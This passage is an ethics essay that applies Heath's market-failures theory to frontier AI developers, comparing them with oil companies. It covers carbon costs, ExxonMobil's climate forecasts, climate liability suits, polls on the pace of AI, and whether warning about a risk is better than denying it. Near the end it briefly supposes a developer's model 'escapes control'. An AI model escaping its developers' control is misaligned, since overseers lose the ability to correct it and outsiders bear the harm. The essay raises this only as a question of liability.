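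Efficiency alone does not determine who should pay for safety. If the fishery pays the dye works $200,000 to treat its waste, both gain, but the result is just as efficient if the works pays for the treatment itself. Heath thinks the works should bear the cost, which seems to assume that the fishery has a right to a clean river. Moriarty argues that almost every real change makes somebody worse off, so in practice Heath must often be appealing to total gains rather than Pareto efficiency. Forcing the works to treat its waste without payment, for example, makes its owner worse off.

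Heath has a fairly good reply in the case of AI. Billions of people cannot bargain with a developer, so an efficient result is likely only if the developer is made responsible. This explains why the developer should pay, and it does not assume that outsiders have any rights.

The reply is less convincing when the people at risk are poor. Suppose a safeguard costs $50 million and removes a danger that gives each of a million people a 1 in 100,000 chance of death. If they are Americans who would each pay $100 for it, they would pay $100 million in total, and the safeguard passes the Kaldor-Hicks test. If they are farmers who could each afford only $2, they would pay $2 million in total, and it fails, even though the danger would kill ten people on average in either group. Unlike a test based on willingness to pay, a theory of rights can treat the two cases alike.

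Appeals to rights have their own difficulty, because if everybody had a right not to be exposed to any risk, nobody could drive, fly a plane over a town or light a stove in a block of flats. So the right can only be against unreasonable risk, and deciding what is unreasonable means weighing costs and benefits again. The test of expected gains, which fits Heath's 2023 book best, is one plausible way to draw the line.

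The two standards therefore agree about the developer that skips a cheap test. They disagree about a release whose benefits exceed its risks in total but not for some of the people at risk. Under the rights standard, those people have a complaint that other people's gains do not remove, and this seems to describe the wrong more accurately. Heath's theory can still be useful, because a manager who accepts that bystanders have a right against unreasonable risk needs to know which precautions are worth their cost.

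### Who sets the acceptable risk?

Suppose two conscientious executives both accept Heath's theory, but one thinks a release adds 0.001 percentage points to the chance of disaster and the other thinks it adds 0.1. On the figures in the worked example, the first expects 100 deaths and goes ahead, while the second expects 10,000 and may well hold back. Neither has broken a rule, so whether the release happens can depend on the risk estimate of an executive nobody elected.

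Bennett uses the term "managerial discretion" for the room managers have when a theory doesn't give them clear guidance. Friedman worried about this discretion in 1970, arguing that an executive who spends a company's money on social purposes is acting as a civil servant and ought to face election. He concluded that executives should stick to profit. Bennett prefers Heath's theory to Friedman's but thinks it leaves more discretion than it appears to.

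Some of that discretion comes from uncertainty, including the second-best problem. The rest would remain even if managers knew all the facts, because a market can have several efficient outcomes that favour different people, and Pareto efficiency does not rank them. In Bennett's example, some customers of a soft drinks company regret how much they drink and would be better off with high prices, while others are happy with their habits and want low ones. Similarly, a patient with a year to live may want a new AI model released today even if that adds some risk, while a healthy young person may prefer to wait.

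Bennett's solution is for managers to seek democratic guidance on how to interpret their duties, either from the law and its purposes or from public debate. The law provides a single official position but leaves many detailed questions open. Public debate often deals with a particular company's conduct but never reaches an official conclusion. Managers also have to consider whether the people they listen to understand the subject and whether the debate includes everybody affected. Bennett would have managers follow the law's guidance where it exists, but expects public debate to be more useful in most cases.

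His main example is a campaign by the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières for a cheaper pneumonia vaccine. In 2015 only Pfizer and GlaxoSmithKline made the vaccine. Low-income countries could get a reduced price, but Jordan, which had taken in two million Syrian refugees, was too rich to qualify even though it could not afford to vaccinate every child. Heath's theory did not show whether the companies should spend their high profits on research or on lower prices, or which customers should benefit. After the campaign, the companies agreed to let humanitarian organisations buy the vaccine at the lowest global price.

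Frontier AI is a harder case in almost every respect. The law gives little guidance on how much risk is acceptable, since SB 53 sets no limit and the EU's code lets developers write their own criteria. The public cannot see much of the evidence, and most of the people at risk live outside the countries where the debate is most active. A developer also cannot exempt people who object from a catastrophe, whereas a drug company can offer one group a lower price.

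Companies also shape the debate they are supposed to learn from. Bennett notes that businesses have paid for fake grassroots groups to support them, so managers should be sceptical of claims that their critics do not represent the public. He says managers must, at the very least, not spoil the discussion. An AI company that funds misleading election advertisements cannot treat the resulting confusion as permission to decide for itself.

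### What a poll can authorise

Opinion polls show more directly what the public thinks. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, report on a poll about the pace of AI development in the United States, which the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC published in October 2026. It found that 64% of adults thought the pace was too fast, 27% about right and 8% too slow. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Only about half said the same about promoting innovation, and slightly fewer about competing with China.

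Other polls found similar results. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that 63% held this view in February, while 2% said AI was advancing too slowly and 16% were unsure. In a survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026), 65% said the government had done too little to regulate AI, including majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans.

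These results are good evidence against a developer's claim that it is moving quickly because the public wants it to. They also give some support to an executive who slows down and is accused of imposing her private opinions on everyone else.

She cannot learn from them how much risk people would accept. The AP-NORC question was about speed, and people can want AI to slow down for reasons unrelated to catastrophe. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota who spoke to Ortutay and Sanders, was most worried about losing his job to self-driving trucks. Someone who answers "too fast" has not chosen between a risk of 0.1% and one of 0.01%, and may know little about what either would involve.

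Polls also don't settle who should decide. A Fox News poll found that eight in ten voters favoured careful development, but they disagreed about who should oversee AI: 28% chose the technology industry, 26% state governments and 24% Congress. An executive could find some support in the poll for almost any arrangement, including making the decision herself.

Even a clear majority in favour of speed would not authorise a developer to endanger everyone. A majority of Americans cannot consent on behalf of the minority who object, and Americans are only about 4% of the people at risk. A legislature can sometimes bind a minority because, unlike a poll, it hears evidence, answers to voters and has to respect people's rights.

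A poll can therefore do more to support caution than to support imposing risk. A company usually needs no public mandate to test its product for another month, but it needs much stronger authority to put strangers' lives at risk. Patients who might benefit from the product do have a reason to object to a long delay. Bennett suggests that managers' readings of public opinion should be open to challenge. A developer could make that possible by publishing, before it releases a model, the largest risk it is willing to impose and why it thinks the public would accept that risk.

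## Fossil fuel companies as a test case

Oil companies have spent much longer than AI developers selling a product that harms outsiders, and economists have tried for decades to price that harm. The industry is therefore a useful test of Heath's theory. If the theory can't be used to guide an oil company sensibly, it is unlikely to work better for AI, where the size of the risk is even more disputed.

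### The unpaid cost of a barrel

Burning a barrel of oil releases about 0.43 tonnes of carbon dioxide. Economists measure the harm with the social cost of carbon, which is the total damage, in dollars, that one extra tonne does to everyone, now and in the future. *Comprehensive Evidence Implies a Higher Social Cost of CO₂* (Rennert, Errickson and colleagues, 2022) put it at $185, when the US government was using $51. By that estimate, each barrel does about $80 of damage. If a barrel sells for $70 and nobody taxes the carbon, the buyer pays less than half of its full cost.

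Much of the damage will happen decades from now, so the estimate depends on the discount rate, which sets how much less a future loss counts than a present one. Rennert and colleagues prefer a rate of 2%, but they also tried others:

| Discount rate | Cost per tonne | Cost per barrel |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | $80 | $34 |
| 2.5% | $118 | $51 |
| 2% | $185 | $80 |
| 1.5% | $308 | $132 |

Even at 2%, their range of likely values runs from $44 to $413 a tonne.

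Several newer estimates are higher. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) adopted $190 in 2023. In 2024, Frances Moore and colleagues combined published estimates with a survey of experts and found an average of $283, while the economists Adrien Bilal and Diego Känzig estimated more than $1,000. In 2025 the Trump administration withdrew the federal figures and told agencies to stop using them wherever the law allowed. Eighty dollars a barrel is a reasonable working figure, but it may well be too low.

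### Heath on climate policy

In *Philosophical Foundations of Climate Change Policy* (2021), Heath treats climate change as a collective action problem, like the newspapers left on the subway, rather than mainly as a question of how to share wealth fairly between countries or generations. He proposes a carbon price guided by the best estimate of the social cost of carbon. He defends discounting and assumes economies will keep growing, so people in the future will probably be richer than people today.

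If every government charged that price, an oil company could compete as hard as it liked, because drivers would buy petrol only for journeys that were worth the full cost to them. But Heath's book is mainly about what governments should do. We have to turn to his business ethics to work out what a company owes while governments charge too little.

A carbon price also compensates nobody by itself. If the United States collected $80 on every barrel and spent the money at home, a farmer in Niger would benefit from the lower emissions but receive nothing for the damage that continued. Heath's framing plays down this complaint, but it is serious because many of the people harmed most have emitted very little.

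### The seller or the driver?

The dye works dumps its own waste, whereas most of an oil company's emissions come from customers burning its fuel. Accountants count these under "scope 3", and emissions from the company's own wells and refineries under "scope 1". A company could say it is responsible only for its scope 1 emissions.

Whether the company or drivers pay makes little difference to efficiency. If the government charges the company $80 a barrel, the company raises its prices and drivers buy less. If it charges drivers instead, they also buy less. It should not charge both the full amount, because that would collect $160 for $80 of damage. Producers are usually easier to charge because there are far fewer of them than drivers.

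Under Heath's theory, the key fact is that the company profits from the missing $80, even if somebody else burns the fuel. The fuel is meant to be burned, so the company cannot treat burning it as a customer's unexpected misuse. A chapter published by E-International Relations argues that consumers and states share the responsibility, but that oil companies bear a significant part of it because they helped to shape and defend an economy that depends on fossil fuels. That seems right. A commuter with no bus to catch also has a better excuse than a company that could invest its profits elsewhere.

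### What an oil company would have to do

Heath's advice, as Bennett summarises it, is to act as if the market were perfectly competitive. Carbon would have a price in a perfect market, so an oil company would apparently have to add $80 to the price of a $70 barrel. Its customers would then buy the same oil from a rival for $70, and the company would lose its business with very little benefit to the climate.

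The company could choose to leave the business, but if it sold its wells, the buyer would keep pumping. If it closed them instead, the price of oil would rise slightly, so rivals would pump more and drivers would use less. If rivals replaced half of each barrel the company left in the ground, closing a well would prevent $40 of damage per barrel instead of $80.

Whether that is worth doing depends on how much the well's oil costs to produce. A well that produces oil for $50 a barrel earns $20 a barrel. Closing it costs the company that $20 and costs other people almost nothing, because the oil its rivals add is expensive to produce and the journeys drivers give up are the ones they valued least. Closing it also saves $40 a barrel, so the closure does more good than harm. A well that produces oil for $10 a barrel earns $60, so closing it would cost more than it saved. With carbon at the old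 federal figure of $51 a tonne, closing a well would save only $11 a barrel, and both wells should stay open.

On these figures, an oil company following the theory would close its expensive wells, stop drilling new ones like them, and sell the rest of its oil at the market price while supporting a carbon tax that binds everybody. Not every oil company would have to shut down. The excuse that rivals would take its customers covers only part of what a company does, and does not cover methane leaks, for example. The International Energy Agency estimated in 2023 that oil and gas companies could avoid about 40% of their methane emissions at no net cost, because they could sell the gas they captured. A company that lets such gas escape has not minimised its externalities, whatever its rivals do.

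A company that supports a carbon tax has to do more than say so. ExxonMobil has endorsed one for years, but in 2021 Greenpeace's journalists secretly filmed one of its lobbyists, Keith McCoy, saying that the tax would never happen and that supporting it gave the company a talking point. ExxonMobil's chief executive said that McCoy's comments did not represent the company's position. BP also supports carbon pricing in principle, but in 2018 it spent about $13 million to defeat a proposed carbon fee in Washington State, arguing that the measure was badly designed and exempted some large emitters. That was a fair kind of objection, but the fee would have started at just $15 a tonne, or about $6 a barrel. Washington's voters rejected it, and they did not get the version BP preferred.

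### When a cartel helps the climate

Oil producers have also exploited a market failure that helped the climate. Standard Oil was the original example of an American monopoly. After the courts broke it up, a small group of companies known as the Seven Sisters dominated the world market, and since the 1970s OPEC, a cartel of oil-exporting states, has had the most power over prices. Under Heath's rule against exploiting market power, all of them should have charged less. Bennett points out that cheaper oil would have meant more burning, so charging less would probably have led to a worse outcome.

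Suppose a barrel of oil costs $30 to produce and does $80 of damage, so that its full cost is $110. A cartel price of $70 would be $40 too low, while a competitive price of $30 would be $80 too low. This is an example of the second-best problem in a large, real industry.

A cartel is still a poor substitute for a carbon tax. It keeps the extra money, which the public could have used to adapt to a hotter climate or to cut other taxes. It also raises the price of oil without raising the price of coal, which releases more carbon dioxide for the same energy. After the price shocks of the 1970s, American power stations replaced much of their oil with coal. High prices also paid for drilling in expensive places such as the North Sea. Bennett cautions that nobody can be sure exactly where the balance lies. His example gives an oil producer a good reason to ignore Heath's advice about prices, but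 no reason to mislead anyone about the climate.

### What ExxonMobil predicted and what it said

The best evidence of what an oil company knew comes from *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections*, a 2023 paper by Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes. They searched 32 internal documents and 72 scientific papers by the company's researchers, and found 16 forecasts of global temperature in documents from 1977 to 2003. Company scientists built or ran the models behind 12 of these, often with academic colleagues, and took the other four from outside research.

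Supran and colleagues then compared the forecasts with the temperatures that followed. Ten of the 16 were consistent with the record, or 12 after allowing for differences between the expected and actual build-up of greenhouse gases. Depending on the method of counting, between 63% and 83% of the forecasts were accurate. The average forecast was 0.20°C of warming per decade, which matched independent research within the margin of error. ExxonMobil's scientists also correctly predicted that human-caused warming would become detectable around 2000, give or take five years.

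In 2000 the company's chief executive, Lee Raymond, wrote that the world lacked "sufficient scientific understanding of climate change to make reasonable predictions". His successor, Rex Tillerson, still stressed uncertainty about the main causes in 2013. The Global Climate Coalition, an industry lobby group whose members included Exxon, spent the 1990s casting doubt on the science and fighting limits on emissions. In 1995 its own technical advisers wrote that the basis of the greenhouse effect was "well established and cannot be denied".

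ExxonMobil denies that it knew the truth and hid it. In 2019 it won a trial in New York, where the state had accused it of misleading investors about the cost of future climate rules, though the judge added that he was not absolving it of responsibility for climate change. Two of the three researchers disclose that they have advised plaintiffs in suits against the industry. Five of the 12 documents that contained the forecasts were published scientific papers, which anyone with access to a good library could have read.

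This last point changes the charge against ExxonMobil more than it weakens it. The company had no knowledge of the climate that university scientists lacked. But few voters or customers read scientific journals, and the company's public statements encouraged them to underestimate what its scientists knew. Heath's 2023 list forbids creating information asymmetries as well as exploiting them, and a firm can create one about facts that are already published. More evidence may come from previously undisclosed documents about the company's internal deliberations, which *New Documents Add to Evidence in Climate Deception Case Against ExxonMobil* (Kusnetz, 2026) reports the Massachusetts attorney general has filed.

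### Tracing damage to one producer

Until recently a company could also say that no one could link its oil to any particular person's loss. Callahan and Mankin (2025) argue in *Carbon majors and the scientific case for climate liability* that this is no longer true. They ran a simple climate model with all historical emissions, then again without one company's emissions, including those from the fuel its customers burned. The difference between the two runs is the warming that would not have happened without that company's emissions. For Chevron, it is about 0.025°C of the more than 1°C of warming by 2020.

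They then estimated how much this warming raised the temperature of each region's five hottest days of the year, and used data on past heatwaves to convert the extra heat into lost income. Emissions linked to Chevron very likely caused between $791 billion and $3.6 trillion of losses from 1991 to 2020. For Saudi Aramco the central estimate is $2.05 trillion, and for all 111 producers in the study it is $28 trillion. Tropical regions lost the most. These estimates exclude losses from floods, storms and rising seas.

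Everett and Tomb (2025), in *The Faux Science of Outlawing Fossil Fuels*, accuse Callahan and Mankin of assuming without evidence that emissions cause catastrophic warming. The only assumption the study makes about warming is the well-established one that carbon dioxide warms the planet, and its method works even if that warming is not catastrophic. The link between hot days and lost income is less certain, which is one reason the range for Chevron is so wide. The method also attributes all the damage from each barrel to its producer. If another study attributed the same damage to the airline that burned the fuel, a court that used both studies would count that damage twice.

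The losses also exclude the enormous benefits people got from the fuel. Those benefits are a good argument against the view that the world should never have burned oil, but they don't answer the complaint about the missing $80, because a carbon price would have let people keep buying every barrel that was worth its full cost to them.

### The suits against oil companies

Governments across the United States have sued oil companies for climate damage but have so far received no money. Inside Climate News' *Boulder, Colorado, and Big Oil Prepare for High-Stakes Clash in Supreme Court* reported in August 2026 that none of these cases had reached trial. Worldwide, only a small fraction of climate suits had succeeded by May 2025, and none of those had produced liability damages, according to Insurance Journal's *Scientists Tally Oil Majors’ Climate Damage With Eye to Legal Liability* (2025).

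Multnomah County, Oregon, brought one of the largest lawsuits after a heatwave killed 69 people there in 2021. It is seeking more than $51 billion for public nuisance, negligence, fraud and trespass. The defendants filed more than 20 motions to dismiss, and on 2 November 2026 a judge denied all but one of them (Multnomah County, 2026).

A case from Colorado may decide whether any of the suits can continue. The city and county of Boulder sued ExxonMobil and Suncor in 2018, and the US Supreme Court heard arguments on 5 October 2026. The companies argue that the Constitution and the federal Clean Air Act prevent states from applying their own law to global emissions (Drugmand, 2026, *Big Oil And Boulder, Colorado Face Off At US Supreme Court*). They also warn that the case would let juries make energy policy (Law360, *Oil Cos. Insist High Court Must End Colo. Climate Suit*). Boulder's lawyer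 replied, "This case is not about emissions. It's about deception and about producers".

Several justices doubted the constitutional argument, but Justice Brett Kavanaugh suggested that Boulder faced a "wall of precedents" on pollution that crosses state lines. The Court could dismiss the appeal as premature, or it could split 4–4 because Justice Samuel Alito is not taking part. Either result would let Boulder's suit go ahead for now. The law firm Beveridge & Diamond expects a decision before July 2027. Some Republicans in Congress have introduced bills to protect the industry from such suits.

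The companies have a reasonable point about juries. Letting each state set its own penalty would be a clumsy way to price carbon, and a single national tax would be much better. But no such tax exists, and according to the law firm Jenner & Block, the EPA concluded in February 2026 that it had never had the authority to regulate greenhouse gases from vehicles in response to climate change. If the companies win, federal law will keep the states from charging for the damage, even though the federal government declines to charge for it itself. More than 40 years after Exxon's scientists forecast the warming, the law has not made the company pay for it, which is discouraging for anyone who expects the courts to price AI risk in time.

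### How far the comparison with AI goes

Climate change has already killed people and caused financial losses, while an AI catastrophe may never happen. This difference was smaller when the oil companies made their most important choices. In 1982 Exxon's managers had a forecast with wide error bars and could see very little damage, so an AI developer today is more like Exxon in 1982 than ExxonMobil now. But Exxon's forecast rested on physics that scientists had studied since the nineteenth century, and nobody has a comparable theory of how capable AI systems will behave. An AI company therefore has better grounds for doubting the danger than Exxon had, unless its private evidence contradicts its public statements.

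In the worked example, an AI release that adds 0.1 percentage points to the chance of disaster costs outsiders $100 billion, as much as burning 1.25 billion barrels of oil, or roughly 12 days of the world's consumption. If the release adds only 0.001 points, it costs them as much as burning 12.5 million barrels, or about three hours of consumption. Estimates of the cost of carbon range from $51 to more than $1,000 a tonne, a twentyfold disagreement about the average damage from something scientists can measure. Estimates of AI risk differ at least a hundredfold, so a government has a much better chance of getting a carbon tax roughly right than a tax on AI risk.

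The number of firms also matters. Chevron is among the largest producers in history, and it accounts for about a fortieth of the warming. Only a handful of companies train the most capable AI models, so one that holds back can make more difference than an oil company that closes a well, and "our customers would buy it elsewhere" is a weaker excuse. But Callahan and Mankin could remove one company's emissions from their climate model because warming is close to a sum of everybody's emissions. AI risk may not add up like that, since removing one of several equally dangerous AI models may change almost nothing.

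Warming is also mostly gradual. If a carbon tax turns out to be too low, a government can raise it next year, and most of the people harmed in the meantime will still be alive to receive compensation. Climate change could bring sudden losses, such as the collapse of an ice sheet, but it has given decades of warning. An AI catastrophe might happen before anybody corrected the price. An oil company that sells at the market price while campaigning for a carbon tax has a fairly good defence for its cheapest wells, because a late tax still prevents most of the later damage. That defence is much weaker for a developer that releases a dangerous model while campaigning for regulation, since the rules may come too late to prevent any of the harm.

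Other verdicts about oil companies apply to AI developers with little change. A developer that skips a cheap safety test is like an oil company that leaves a leaking pipe unrepaired, and neither can blame its rivals for its own failure to take a precaution it could easily afford. The rules against misleading the public and against fighting a well-designed remedy also carry over, because they do not depend on the size of the harm. It is harder to divide responsibility between the developer and its customers, as between the oil company and the driver. A developer whose own model escapes control resembles the dye works, since the harm does not require any customer to do wrong. When a terrorist misuses a model, the developer can say that it never meant to sell that service, whereas an oil company cannot say the same about the burning of its fuel. But the developer can foresee some misuse, and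 it controls the filters that make misuse harder.

### Is it worse to warn or to deny?

Oil companies denied a danger they had forecast. Several heads of AI companies instead warn publicly about a danger they are adding to, which can be seen as either more honest or more outrageous than the oil companies' denial.

Suppose two dye works each dump waste that costs a fishery $300,000 a year. One owner admits that the waste kills fish and asks for a law requiring all dye works to treat it. The other knows the same facts but pays for advertisements blaming the weather. If the advertisements delay the law by five years, they cost each affected fishery another $1.5 million. The second owner has done more harm and broken more of Heath's rules, although both dump the same waste in the river.

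The owner who warns about his waste has still not treated any of it, and he has less of an excuse than an owner who honestly believes the waste is harmless. This is probably why people find it galling when an AI executive puts the chance of a very bad outcome at 25% and then announces a new model. But the executive has no less of an excuse than ExxonMobil, whose scientists also knew about the risk. If two firms understand the harm equally well and do the same damage, the one that warns about it is in a better moral position.

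The law may not always treat an AI developer better for being open about its risks. Boulder's case depends heavily on allegations of deception, and a developer that has warned everybody for years would be hard to sue on that ground. But its warnings would help a plaintiff claiming negligence to show that it could foresee the harm. Lawyers could therefore reasonably advise an AI company to say less. That would be bad for the public, since warnings are among the few things that let outsiders prepare or ask for better laws.

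How much credit a warning deserves depends on what the company does next. A developer risks little by saying that AI could be catastrophic, and the statement may even impress investors because it implies that the product is powerful. A warning deserves more credit if it includes the company's own test results, and still more if the company accepts the rule that the warning implies. ExxonMobil risked little by supporting a carbon tax while Congress had no intention of passing one, and an AI developer will likewise risk little by supporting strict rules until a legislature is about to vote on them.
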